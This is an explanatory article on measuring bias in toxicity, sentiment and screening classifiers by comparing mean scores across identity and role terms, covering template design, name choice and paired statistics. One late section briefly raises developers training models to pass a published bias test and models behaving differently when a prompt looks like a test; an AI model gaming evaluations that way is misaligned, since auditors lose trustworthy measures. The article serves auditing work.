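# Testing text classifiers for bias by comparing mean scores across demographic and role terms

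## What the test measures and why classifiers need it

A text classifier sorts passages of text into classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, positive and negative reviews, or suitable and unsuitable job applications. Most classifiers give each passage a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning a stronger match with the class. One common way to test a classifier for bias is to run it on texts that mention different kinds of people, average the scores for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. If harmless sentences about Muslims score as more toxic than the same sentences about Christians, the classifier has a fault that may not show in its overall accuracy.

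Much of the method comes from work that researchers at Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw published in 2018. They had noticed that classifiers of online comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing the word "gay".

### Scores and thresholds

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on five short, harmless sentences. "Some people are gay" received a toxicity score of 0.98. The score was 0.46 when "Muslim" replaced "gay", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight".

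The operator treats a text as belonging to the class, for example by flagging it as toxic, when its score is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, only the sentence about gay people counts as toxic. At 0.4, the sentence about Muslims does too. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns both a numeric score for each category of harm, such as hate or violence, and a yes-or-no field named "flagged". Some systems return only the yes or no. These answers can be scored as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and their average is then the share of texts that the system flagged.

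A classifier's false positive rate is the share of texts outside the class that it wrongly puts in the class, and its false negative rate is the share of texts inside the class that it misses. A toxicity classifier's false positive rate is therefore calculated only from non-toxic comments. On the five harmless sentences above, the false positive rate is 20% at a threshold of 0.7 and 40% at 0.4. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but usually increases false negatives.

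Garg and colleagues describe the 0.98 as meaning "98% likely to be toxic", but scores often can't be read this way. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, Jigsaw's free toxicity classifier and for years the standard tool in the field. Perspective's score does not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is or how many human raters would agree. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any ordinary forum. Researchers then label text as toxic using a score threshold such as 0.7, which they choose ad hoc and often don't report. So a difference of 0.1 between two groups has no fixed meaning across classifiers, and its practical effect depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

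### Where classifiers work in 2026

Publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media used Perspective in their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. But automated moderation is growing. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely more on advanced AI and less on outside contractors to enforce its content rules, while keeping people for high-risk decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

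Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average, but employees say that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down legitimate posts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both claims could be true, because the average over all posts can improve even if the errors are concentrated in posts about, or by, a few groups. The average error rate would not reveal this. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an essay for the digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) want companies to audit their automated systems for bias regularly, with particular attention to marginalised communities and to languages with little training data.

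Developers also use classifiers to filter chatbot conversations. They can check the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both, and OpenAI suggests using the results to block content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the accounts that submit it. Developers use classifiers while building language models, too. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers in which developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If the filter removes harmless text, the model never learns from it, and evaluating the model with the same classifier will not reveal the loss.

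The same test applies to general-purpose language models when people use them to grade or screen text, because a model that scores a candidate's suitability is acting as a classifier. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), for example, language models score CVs, then score them again with demographic cues added.

Some newer models still have the old fault. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, includes a sentence whose writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not. These are small open models, and a single sentence is only anecdotal evidence. The evidence on stronger models is more reassuring. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* found no change in scores distinguishable from chance for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it warns that this does not imply an absence of bias.

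### How a word acquires an unwanted effect

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest account of the cause. Its classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would probably make a reader leave the conversation. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

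The researchers traced this to word frequencies in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Several other words had a similar skew, and some had almost none.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
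| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

The last column is a rough calculation from figures that Dixon and colleagues published. In a separate sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, about 9,600 of every 100,000 comments would be toxic, and 3% of those, or 288, would contain "gay". The word appears in 500 of every 100,000 comments overall, so about 58% of the comments containing it would be toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments.

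A program that learns by reducing its errors on such data can usually do so by raising the score whenever "gay" appears. This causes errors when the rest of the sentence shows that nobody is attacking anyone. The type of classifier that Dixon and colleagues used can in principle take the surrounding words into account, but it needs enough harmless examples to learn when to do so. By the same arithmetic, the training set held only about 270 harmless comments with the word "gay", so the classifier had little to correct it when it treated the word itself as the sign of toxicity.

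An identity term is a word or name that signals a demographic group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Latoya". A role term is a word for a family, social or occupational role, such as "my daughter" or "nurse". Both can affect a classifier's scores in unwanted ways. For example, if the training comments contain more insults about mothers than about fathers, a harmless remark about "my mother" may score higher than one about "my father". A trigger word is any identity or role term that places a text in one of the groups being compared.

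### Bias in the classifier and unfairness in its use

Every classifier has an intended bias. A toxicity classifier, for example, should score toxic comments higher than harmless ones. A classifier has unintended bias when it behaves differently across groups in a way its task does not call for. Some differences between groups are legitimate. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People use "gay" as an insult but not "straight", so a toxicity classifier that scores the two remarks differently may be working correctly.

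Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias, a property of the model, from unfairness, a harm that results from how somebody uses the model. Suppose a classifier gives high toxicity scores to comments containing "gay", whether or not they are toxic. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, users who want to discuss anything involving the word will find it hard to do so. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear on the site sooner, which puts users who did not use the word at a disadvantage. If the moderators publish all the comments in one batch, the order makes no difference and the bias may not harm any author.

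The same score therefore produces opposite harms, or none, depending on how it is used. A bias test run on the classifier alone can establish the difference in scores. To find out who is harmed, one must also know the threshold, what happens to a text on either side of it, and what the score is for. A high toxicity score counts against a writer, while a high suitability score counts in a candidate's favour.

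### The mean score gap

The mean score gap is the average score of one group's texts minus the average score of another's. Call the groups A and B, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ texts, and write $s(x)$ for the score that the classifier gives to text $x$. Then

$$
\text{gap}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A} s(a_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_B} s(b_j)
$$

where $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the texts in group A and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ those in group B. The five sentences from Garg and colleagues will do as an example. Let group A hold the sentences about gay, Muslim and Jewish people, and group B those about straight and Christian people. The averages are (0.98 + 0.46 + 0.28) / 3 = 0.57 and (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03, so the gap is 0.54. A positive gap means that group A scores higher. Swapping the groups changes only the sign.

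Five versions of one sentence are too few for a real test, since the result could be specific to the phrase "Some people are". Testers usually write many templates, which are sentences with a blank that they fill with different trigger words. Dixon and colleagues filled theirs with about 50 identity terms.

The mean score gap has a direction, unlike some related measures. Garg and colleagues average the absolute size of each change, so a rise of 0.2 on one sentence and a fall of 0.2 on another give 0.2, whereas in a mean score gap the two cancel to zero. By their measure, replacing one identity term with another in short, harmless, real comments changed their original classifier's score by 0.14 on average.

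Dixon and colleagues point out that people often use the scores directly, to sort texts and decide which to look at first. Counting only how many texts in each group score above the threshold would miss differences that affect this order. In a review queue, the difference between 0.02 for "straight" and 0.46 for "Muslim" changes which comment comes first, even if the website never flags anything below 0.7.

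### Three comparisons that people confuse

The formula works for any two piles of texts, and what the gap means depends entirely on how the tester filled them.

The most controlled version of the test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that are identical except for the trigger word, such as "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight." *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) also uses such pairs. It gives language models two fictitious candidates for a real job posting, with the same gender, age, education and work history, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Because nothing else differs, any consistent difference in score comes from the swapped word or name.

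A tester can instead collect natural texts that contain different terms, such as comments with "gay" and comments with "heterosexual". These have the advantage that people actually wrote them, but they differ in much more than one word. On the Wikipedia data, a perfect classifier that gives every toxic comment a 1 and every harmless comment a 0 would average about 0.58 for comments with "gay" and 0.06 for comments with "heterosexual", a gap of 0.52 without any errors. Comparing only the harmless comments removes this distortion, though the two sets may still differ in topic, tone and length. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of safety behaviour in language models, notes that it remains difficult to separate a system's sensitivity to a group from the make-up of the dataset.

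Results from pairs can also conflict with results from natural texts. Garg and colleagues retrained their classifier with one placeholder in place of every identity term on a training list. Swapping those terms could then no longer change the score, so the difference within pairs fell to exactly zero. On real comments, the average difference in false positive rates across identity terms fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but the average difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.114.

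Comparing scores across identity terms is different from comparing scores across texts written by members of different groups. A gay man's comment need not contain the word "gay", and many comments that do contain it come from people who are not gay. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, a dialect, and that researchers have found the same in academic classifiers. Swapping "Black" and "white" in a template would not detect this, because the template stays in standard English. Testers can rarely compare groups of authors directly because, as Dixon and colleagues note, they commonly have no demographic information about authors.

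A classifier like Perspective receives only the text, so two people who post the same sentence get the same score. Any gap between groups of writers has to come from differences in what they write and how they phrase it. A CV identifies the applicant by name, but changing the name on an otherwise identical CV tests only the effect of the name. It doesn't test the effect of differences in how real applicants describe their work.

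## Choosing the terms and the sentences

A tester builds a test set by choosing trigger words and the sentences to put around them. Either choice can create a gap in mean scores, hide one or occasionally reverse its direction.

### Two template sets from 2018

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences. They used it to test 219 systems entered in a research competition to score tweets from 0 to 1 for the strength of an emotion or for how positive the writer felt. The entrants ran their systems on the corpus as a second test set of unknown origin and learned its purpose only after the competition, so nobody could tune a system to pass.

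The corpus has eleven templates. Each has a blank for a person, which sixty words or phrases can fill. Twenty of these are noun phrases in ten matched pairs, such as "my daughter" and "my son" or "my mom" and "my dad". The other forty are first names, ten for each combination of gender (female or male) and race (African American or European American), among them Latoya, Darnell, Heather and Roger. Seven templates also have a blank for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". Twenty words fit each of these, five for each of anger, fear, joy and sadness. The total is

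$$
7 \times 60 \times 20 \; + \; 4 \times 60 = 8{,}640.
$$

Sentences with emotion words make up 97% of the corpus. The other 3% are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market". These barely affect an overall average, although the competition systems tended to show larger differences on them.

The noun phrases are easier to compare than the names. "My mom" and "my dad" match in age, family role and informality, so a sentence containing one can be compared with the same sentence containing the other. No male name is an obvious match for "Latoya", so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared a sentence's average score across all the female names with its average across all the male names.

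The corpus has no correct scores for its sentences, so it can be used to measure a gap in mean scores but not an error rate. The only assumption is that a system should give the same score to two sentences that differ only in a person's gender or race.

Dixon and colleagues built a template set for toxicity classifiers in which each example has a correct label. Half of the 77,000 examples are toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]", and half are harmless, such as "[Identity] people are just like everyone else". The set covers 51 hand-picked identity terms with about 1,500 examples each, so a tester can calculate the false positive and false negative rates for every term. With only harmless sentences, the tester could not detect a classifier that lets through abuse of one group.

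A test set can have many sentences but little variety. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) used five templates from a later version of the Jigsaw set. They produced 75,700 sentences, but 72,000 came from one template, "[name] is a/an [adjective] [identity]". An average over all the sentences is therefore close to the result for that template. Sentences from the same template are also too similar to count as independent evidence.

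Mean scores can differ between groups simply because the groups appear in different sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on HateCheck, a public test set for hate speech classifiers. HateCheck has 421 templates that are the same for all seven groups and another 132 that appear only for some. Of those 132, 81 contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. The models seemed to flag harmless text about some groups more than others, but most of this difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared only the shared templates, and they traced it to the reclaimed slurs. A difference remained on hateful text, where changing only the identity term changed the verdict in 0.9% to 10.5% of the shared templates, depending on the model.

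### Swapping terms in real texts

A tester can swap the trigger words in existing human-written texts instead of writing templates, as Garg and colleagues did with online comments. These texts have the length, digressions and odd phrasing of the input a deployed classifier receives.

Gaps measured on templates may be larger than those on ordinary prose. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase template pairs into more natural sentences, and kept 208 pairs in which the demographic word remained. The distance between the two groups in the internal representations of several models was roughly half as large as with the templates. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. A gap in mean scores may not shrink by the same factor, since these distances are between internal representations, not scores.

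Real texts also contain errors. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation increase the measured name-based bias of language models used as judges. The paper interprets the increase as an artefact but acknowledges that the errors might instead expose a bias that was already there. Controls such as replacing the names with neutral labels could help to decide between these explanations. Until someone runs them, it makes sense to report results for clean and misspelled texts separately.

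The main risk with real texts is that a swap changes the meaning. Replacing "mother" with "father" in a comment about being pregnant produces nonsense, and a classifier may reasonably score nonsense differently. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, give an example from question answering. Adam Smith was born in 1723 and Bessie Smith in 1894, so a system asked for the birth year should change its answer when the name changes. In a toxicity test, replacing "gay" in "That's so gay" can likewise change the correct label. Automatic substitution can't detect these changes, so someone has to read both versions of each text and remove the pairs whose correct labels differ.

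Templates need checking too. Kiritchenko and Mohammad read their sentences and corrected the grammar, for example changing "she" to "her" where the person was the object.

### What a name signals besides race and gender

A first name can suggest a person's age and social class as well as their race and gender. "Nancy" and "Roger", both in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, suggest someone older than "Justin" does.

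*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) uses New York birth records to separate race from class. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the children given the name had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. If a tester compares DaQuan with a name popular among well-educated white parents, a gap in mean scores could come from race, class or both.

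A tester who wants a clear racial signal will tend to pick names that also signal a poorer family. Gaddis asked 7,881 people in the US which race they associated with various names. For Black names given by mothers with the least education, 91.8% of the answers were "Black", compared with 59.5% for those given by mothers with the most.

Stating a person's education does not fully solve the problem, at least with human readers. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected judgments of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people. On average, they assumed that someone with a Black or Hispanic name had less education and a lower income than someone with a white or Asian name. When the researchers stated the person's degree, respondents still placed Black names in a lower class than white ones, although the difference was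 much smaller for an Ivy League degree. A classifier may have learned other associations, which one can check by comparing its scores for DaQuan and Jabari.

Some names are poor signals of race. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, whose names come from an earlier study of word associations, lists Jasmine as African American. Only 33% of the Jasmines in the New York records had Black mothers, and fewer than 65% of Gaddis's respondents thought the name was Black even when it appeared with a typically Black surname, which the corpus doesn't include. If a classifier treats Black and white names differently, an ambiguous name like this will usually make the measured gap too small.

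A name's frequency can also matter. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a common name is more likely to be a single token. An and Rudinger examined 5,748 first names from US voter records and found that white names and male names were single tokens more often than other names.

To find out whether this affects a model's behaviour, they gave BERT, a language model from 2018, multiple-choice questions about social situations. They changed the name in each question and recorded which wrong answers the model chose. If names from two groups led to the same mistakes, a simple program that guessed the group from the pattern of mistakes would be right about half the time. In most comparisons, it was nearly always right. It could tell Black women's names from white women's names when all of them were single tokens, and short names from long ones within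 the same race and gender. Race and token count therefore had separate effects. The results for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker.

Testers can match names on token count, but they have to redo the matching for each model. For example, "Nancy" is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2.

### Why borrowed word lists disagree

Many researchers reuse an existing list of names. Gaddis reviewed 89 experiments that used names to signal race to employers, landlords and others, and found that 37.5% had taken their names from one well-known study or one popular book. Only 17.5% had first tested how people perceived the names.

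The choice of word list can change the measured bias. According to Seshadri and colleagues, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered the lists that earlier studies had used to measure bias and found that the results were unstable and depended heavily on the list. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) took names for the same groups from three published sources, and the sets hardly overlapped. It also signalled the groups through dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male", and the conclusions about bias varied with the type of signal.

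The effect of an explicit label is hard to predict. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), language models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused hardly any when users wrote in a dialect associated with Black speakers. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), models showed more bias against people described as dialect speakers than against people who wrote in dialect. A result for the word "Black" in a template may therefore not hold for names or dialect.

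Some groups have no distinctive names. An and Rudinger point out that first names are a poor guide to disability or sexual orientation, and they could not find enough data to include Native American names. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reviews further problems with inferring gender and race from names, including that it works badly for many trans people. For groups that names identify poorly, identity terms are usually the only practical option.

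### Groups that writers rarely name

Writers often use explicit identity terms to say that somebody is a woman, Black or gay, but rarely to say that somebody is a man, white or heterosexual. An American text is more likely to refer to a "female CEO" than to a "male CEO", because readers will assume that a CEO is a man unless told otherwise. Linguists call this markedness, and they call the group that goes unnamed "unmarked". A template that puts "Black" and "White" in the same blank treats the two words as equivalent, although "White" is much less common in that position.

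Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in sentiment classifiers. They used three sets of templates and six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. One set came from dictionary-style descriptions of jobs, such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." Every sentence in that set is neutral, so any positive or negative label is an error.

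The researchers trained models from four families (RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral) to classify sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They trained each model five times to see how much the results varied. For each group, they calculated how often the model wrongly called a sentence negative and how often it wrongly called one positive, and compared each rate with the average across the six groups.

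The models tended to classify sentences about White people unfavourably. In one set of templates, most models misclassified these sentences as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them misclassified them as positive less often. Across all models and template sets, the White group had either the highest or the lowest rate of sentences misclassified as negative in 58% of cases, and of sentences misclassified as positive in every case. With six groups, any one of them would be at an extreme about a third of the time by chance.

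The pattern also appeared for heterosexual people and, somewhat less consistently, for men when the researchers asked language models for the sentiment without training them on the task. The differences between groups were smaller in newer models. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of sentences wrongly labelled negative averaged 20.7 percentage points in Llama-2-13B and 2.0 points in Llama-3-8B. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and some were poor classifiers.

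Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that markedness is the cause and that the models have no real bias against White people. They have not proved this, and they say that doing so would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that names every group equally often. Another possible cause is that the word "White" appears unusually often in angry discussions of race. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "white" appeared in 0.9% of toxic comments and 0.7% of all comments, which implies that about 12% of the comments containing it were toxic, slightly more than for "black". Either way, the classifier makes more mistakes on sentences with the word. That does not show that it handles texts about white people badly, since most of those texts never mention race.

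A gap of zero between two groups' mean scores can mislead. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives "My neighbour is a nurse" a score of 0.05, and gives 0.25 to both "My neighbour is a Black nurse" and "My neighbour is a White nurse". The gap between the two groups is zero. But if writers mention race mainly when the nurse is Black, real texts about Black nurses will score higher than real texts about white ones.

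Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest including a version with no identity term, such as "a CEO" to compare with "a White CEO", or using a neutral placeholder such as "[RACE]". In the nurse example, comparison with the plain sentence shows that each term adds 0.20 to the score. But the plain sentence does not represent white people, because "a nurse" may be of any race.

### Rewording the templates

Even when the terms are well chosen and the templates treat every group alike, the result can depend on how the tester phrased the sentences. Seshadri and colleagues measured this by rewriting published templates while keeping their meaning. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms, altered the punctuation or added a harmless phrase. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation."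 A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions, and the researchers kept those that a majority approved.

For sentiment, they wrote 40 new versions of the seven Equity Evaluation Corpus templates that contain emotion words. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify sentiment, and used a statistical test to put each template into one of three categories: higher scores for men, higher scores for women, or no significant difference. Thirteen of the 40 new versions fell into a different category from the original.

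| Original template | Original result | New versions: men higher | New versions: women higher | New versions: no significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Person] feels … | men higher | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| [Person] found himself/herself in … | men higher | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| [Person] made me feel … | men higher | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| [Person] told us all about … | men higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The conversation with [person] was … | men higher | 3 | 0 | 3 |
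| The situation makes [person] feel … | men higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I made [person] feel … | no significant difference | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 13 templates whose result changed, nine went from higher scores for men to no significant difference, three went from no significant difference to higher scores for men, and one went from higher scores for men to higher scores for women. This is a serious problem for a test that relies on a single template, but less so for one that uses many, because 28 of the 40 new versions favoured men and only one favoured women. The count of 13 also somewhat overstates how unstable the results were, since a small change in the gap can change whether it is significant.

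For toxicity, Seshadri and colleagues wrote 43 new versions of the five Jigsaw templates and used two measures from Dixon and colleagues. One adds up the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall false positive rate. The other does the same with false negative rates. Rewording lowered the false positive measure by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and raised the false negative measure by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. The original templates therefore made the treatment of harmless text look more uneven than the new versions did, and the treatment of toxic text look much less uneven. For one template, the false negative measure went from about half the false positive measure to about double it, which could have changed which problem a developer chose to fix first.

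Two other tasks gave even more erratic results. One classifier judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the researchers compared how often it correctly answered "unclear" for female and male words. Switching the template from active to passive voice changed the difference from −0.114 to 0.175. In a fill-in-the-blank task, the model associated 21.7% of positive traits more with men than with women when the template described a person with "is", 66.5% when it used "was", and 6.1% when it used "can be described as".

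### Whether newer models are as sensitive

Newer language models still react to wording, but some of the variation is random. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with 200 statements containing stereotypes, phrasing the question in five equivalent ways. In 17.1% of cases, a model did not give the same answer to all five. Because models sometimes change their answer even when the question stays the same, a fairer test compared three different wordings with three identical ones. Answers changed in 10.5% and 6.3% of cases respectively, so rewording added about four percentage points. The ranking of the models from least to most biased was mostly stable across wordings.

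Gan and colleagues also measured how much varying the templates reduces an audit's error. From a large collection of answers to 360 templates, which differed in task, tone, wording and the role given to the model, they simulated small audits of 200 answers each and compared them with the result for the full collection. Audits that used a single template were off by 10.63 percentage points on average, compared with 1.86 for audits that spread their answers at random over all the templates.

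Developers might train a model to pass a well-known test in its published wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, checked for this by rewording its prompts, which ask a model to rate places on topics such as intelligence. Neither of the two closed models it checked was less biased under the original wording. But when the rating scale was reversed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 61% of the intelligence questions that gave a place's coordinates, up from 10%. An average that leaves out refusals would then cover far fewer places.

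Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models descriptions of people, such as someone with a moustache, and recorded which pronoun each model preferred. Mentioning gender in the prompt, or phrasing it as an instruction, changed the preferred pronoun in roughly half the cases for most models, generally making "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Small edits to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias. The models were fairly small and chose words instead of scoring texts, so a classifier may be less affected by such wording.

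*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It examined 26 pairs of very similar sentences in its own test set and concluded that such small differences had little effect on its measure of fairness. But this is a small sample of mild changes. The results from Gan and colleagues are better evidence for the newer models, and they support using many templates even when the budget is small.

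### A checklist for a test set

1. Write sentences like the ones the classifier will receive in use, in similar lengths and styles. Include texts that belong to the class and texts that don't, and label them.
2. Put every trigger word into every template. If a template makes sense only for some groups, report it separately.
3. Use several terms for each group, and show the result for each term so that readers can see whether one of them drives the gap.
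4. Choose names from data on how people perceive them. *Validated Names Selection*, an online tool, covers 600 names that people in the US have rated for race, citizenship, income and education. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, provide race ratings for 1,000 first names and ratings on 26 other characteristics for 336 of them. Match the groups on class, age, frequency and token count as far as possible.
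5. Add a version of each sentence without an identity term.
6. Write at least five wordings of each template, and give each template equal weight in the average, however many sentences it produces.
7. Have people read the pairs before anyone sees the scores, and remove those in which the swap changes the correct label or produces nonsense. Include readers from the groups concerned.
8. Swap the same terms in a sample of real texts and compare the result with the one from the templates.
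9. Count refusals and unusable answers for each group.
10. Fix the terms and sentences before running the test, and publish them with the scores. Keep some templates private for later tests, so that developers can't train a classifier to pass them.

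## Calculating the gap between two groups

Once the test set is ready, the calculation takes only subtraction and averaging.

1. Run the classifier on both texts in every counterfactual pair, such as the same sentence with "my mother" and with "my father".
2. Subtract one score from the other, always in the same order.
3. Average the differences within each template.
4. Average the results across templates. This is the mean score gap.

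If there are $K$ templates and template $k$ produces $m_k$ pairs of texts $(a_{ki}, b_{ki})$, then

$$
\bar d_k = \frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{i=1}^{m_k}\bigl[s(a_{ki}) - s(b_{ki})\bigr], \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar d_k .
$$

Step 3 keeps a template with many pairs from dominating the result, as one would in the Jigsaw set.

Suppose a tester checks a toxicity classifier with eight templates and three pairs of role terms: mother and father, sister and brother, aunt and uncle. In "I had lunch with [person] today", the scores within the three pairs differ by 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05, an average of 0.06. The table shows invented scores for all eight templates, averaged separately over the three female terms and the three male terms.

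| Template | Female terms | Male terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had lunch with [person] today. | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| [Person] works at the library. | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| [Person] talks far too much. | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| We are visiting [person] in June. | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| [Person] is a liar and a cheat. | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| [Person] never listens to anyone. | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
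| [Person] is a complete idiot. | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| [Person] is so annoying. | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | **0.34** | **0.31** | **0.03** |

The differences add up to 0.24, so the mean gap is 0.24 / 8 = 0.03. On average, this classifier scores a sentence 0.03 higher when it mentions a female relative.

### Why pairing helps

The scores in the table range from 0.03 to 0.84, mostly because some of the sentences are insults and others are not. The differences within pairs range only from −0.01 to 0.06. Each score is part sentence effect and part trigger word effect, and subtracting one score in a pair from the other removes the sentence effect, which they share.

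Pairing gives the same gap as subtracting one mean from the other (0.34 − 0.31 = 0.03), but it makes the estimate more precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is how much an estimate would typically vary if the tester repeated the test with new templates. The standard error here is about 0.008 with pairs. It would be about 0.144, nearly five times the gap, if the scores for female and male terms had come from two unrelated sets of eight sentences.

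Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula behind this. Miller compares two language models on the same questions, but the arithmetic is the same for two trigger words in the same sentences. With $n$ pairs, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the average difference is

$$
\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}.
$$

The covariance measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is zero for unrelated sentences and large for counterfactual pairs. When both groups' scores vary equally, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a share equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which is an arithmetic slip. In the eight-template example, the correlation is above 0.99.

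Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference between the students if both took the same exam.

Wang also measures noise that pairing does not remove. A language model can give different answers to the same text on different runs, and running each text several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference was statistically significant. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

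Subtraction also does not remove every effect of the sentence, because a trigger word can change the score more in one sentence than in another. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced pronouns in real online comments with the names of controversial public figures. The names tended to change a toxicity classifier's score less when the original comment already scored high (correlation −0.48). The same classifier may therefore show a smaller gap on a test set full of obvious insults than on one full of harmless remarks.

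### What a paired t-test asks

Seven of the eight differences in the example are positive. A paired t-test asks how easily chance could produce such a result if the true average difference, over all the templates the tester might have written, were zero. It divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$
t = \frac{\text{mean difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.03}{0.0227/\sqrt{8}} \approx 3.74.
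$$

If there were no true gap, a test with eight templates would produce a value at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 0.7% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. The standard error also gives a confidence interval for the gap.

The test assumes that the differences are independent of each other and, in small samples, roughly follow a bell curve. To avoid assuming a bell curve, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in *Gender Bias in BERT*. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have higher ranks.

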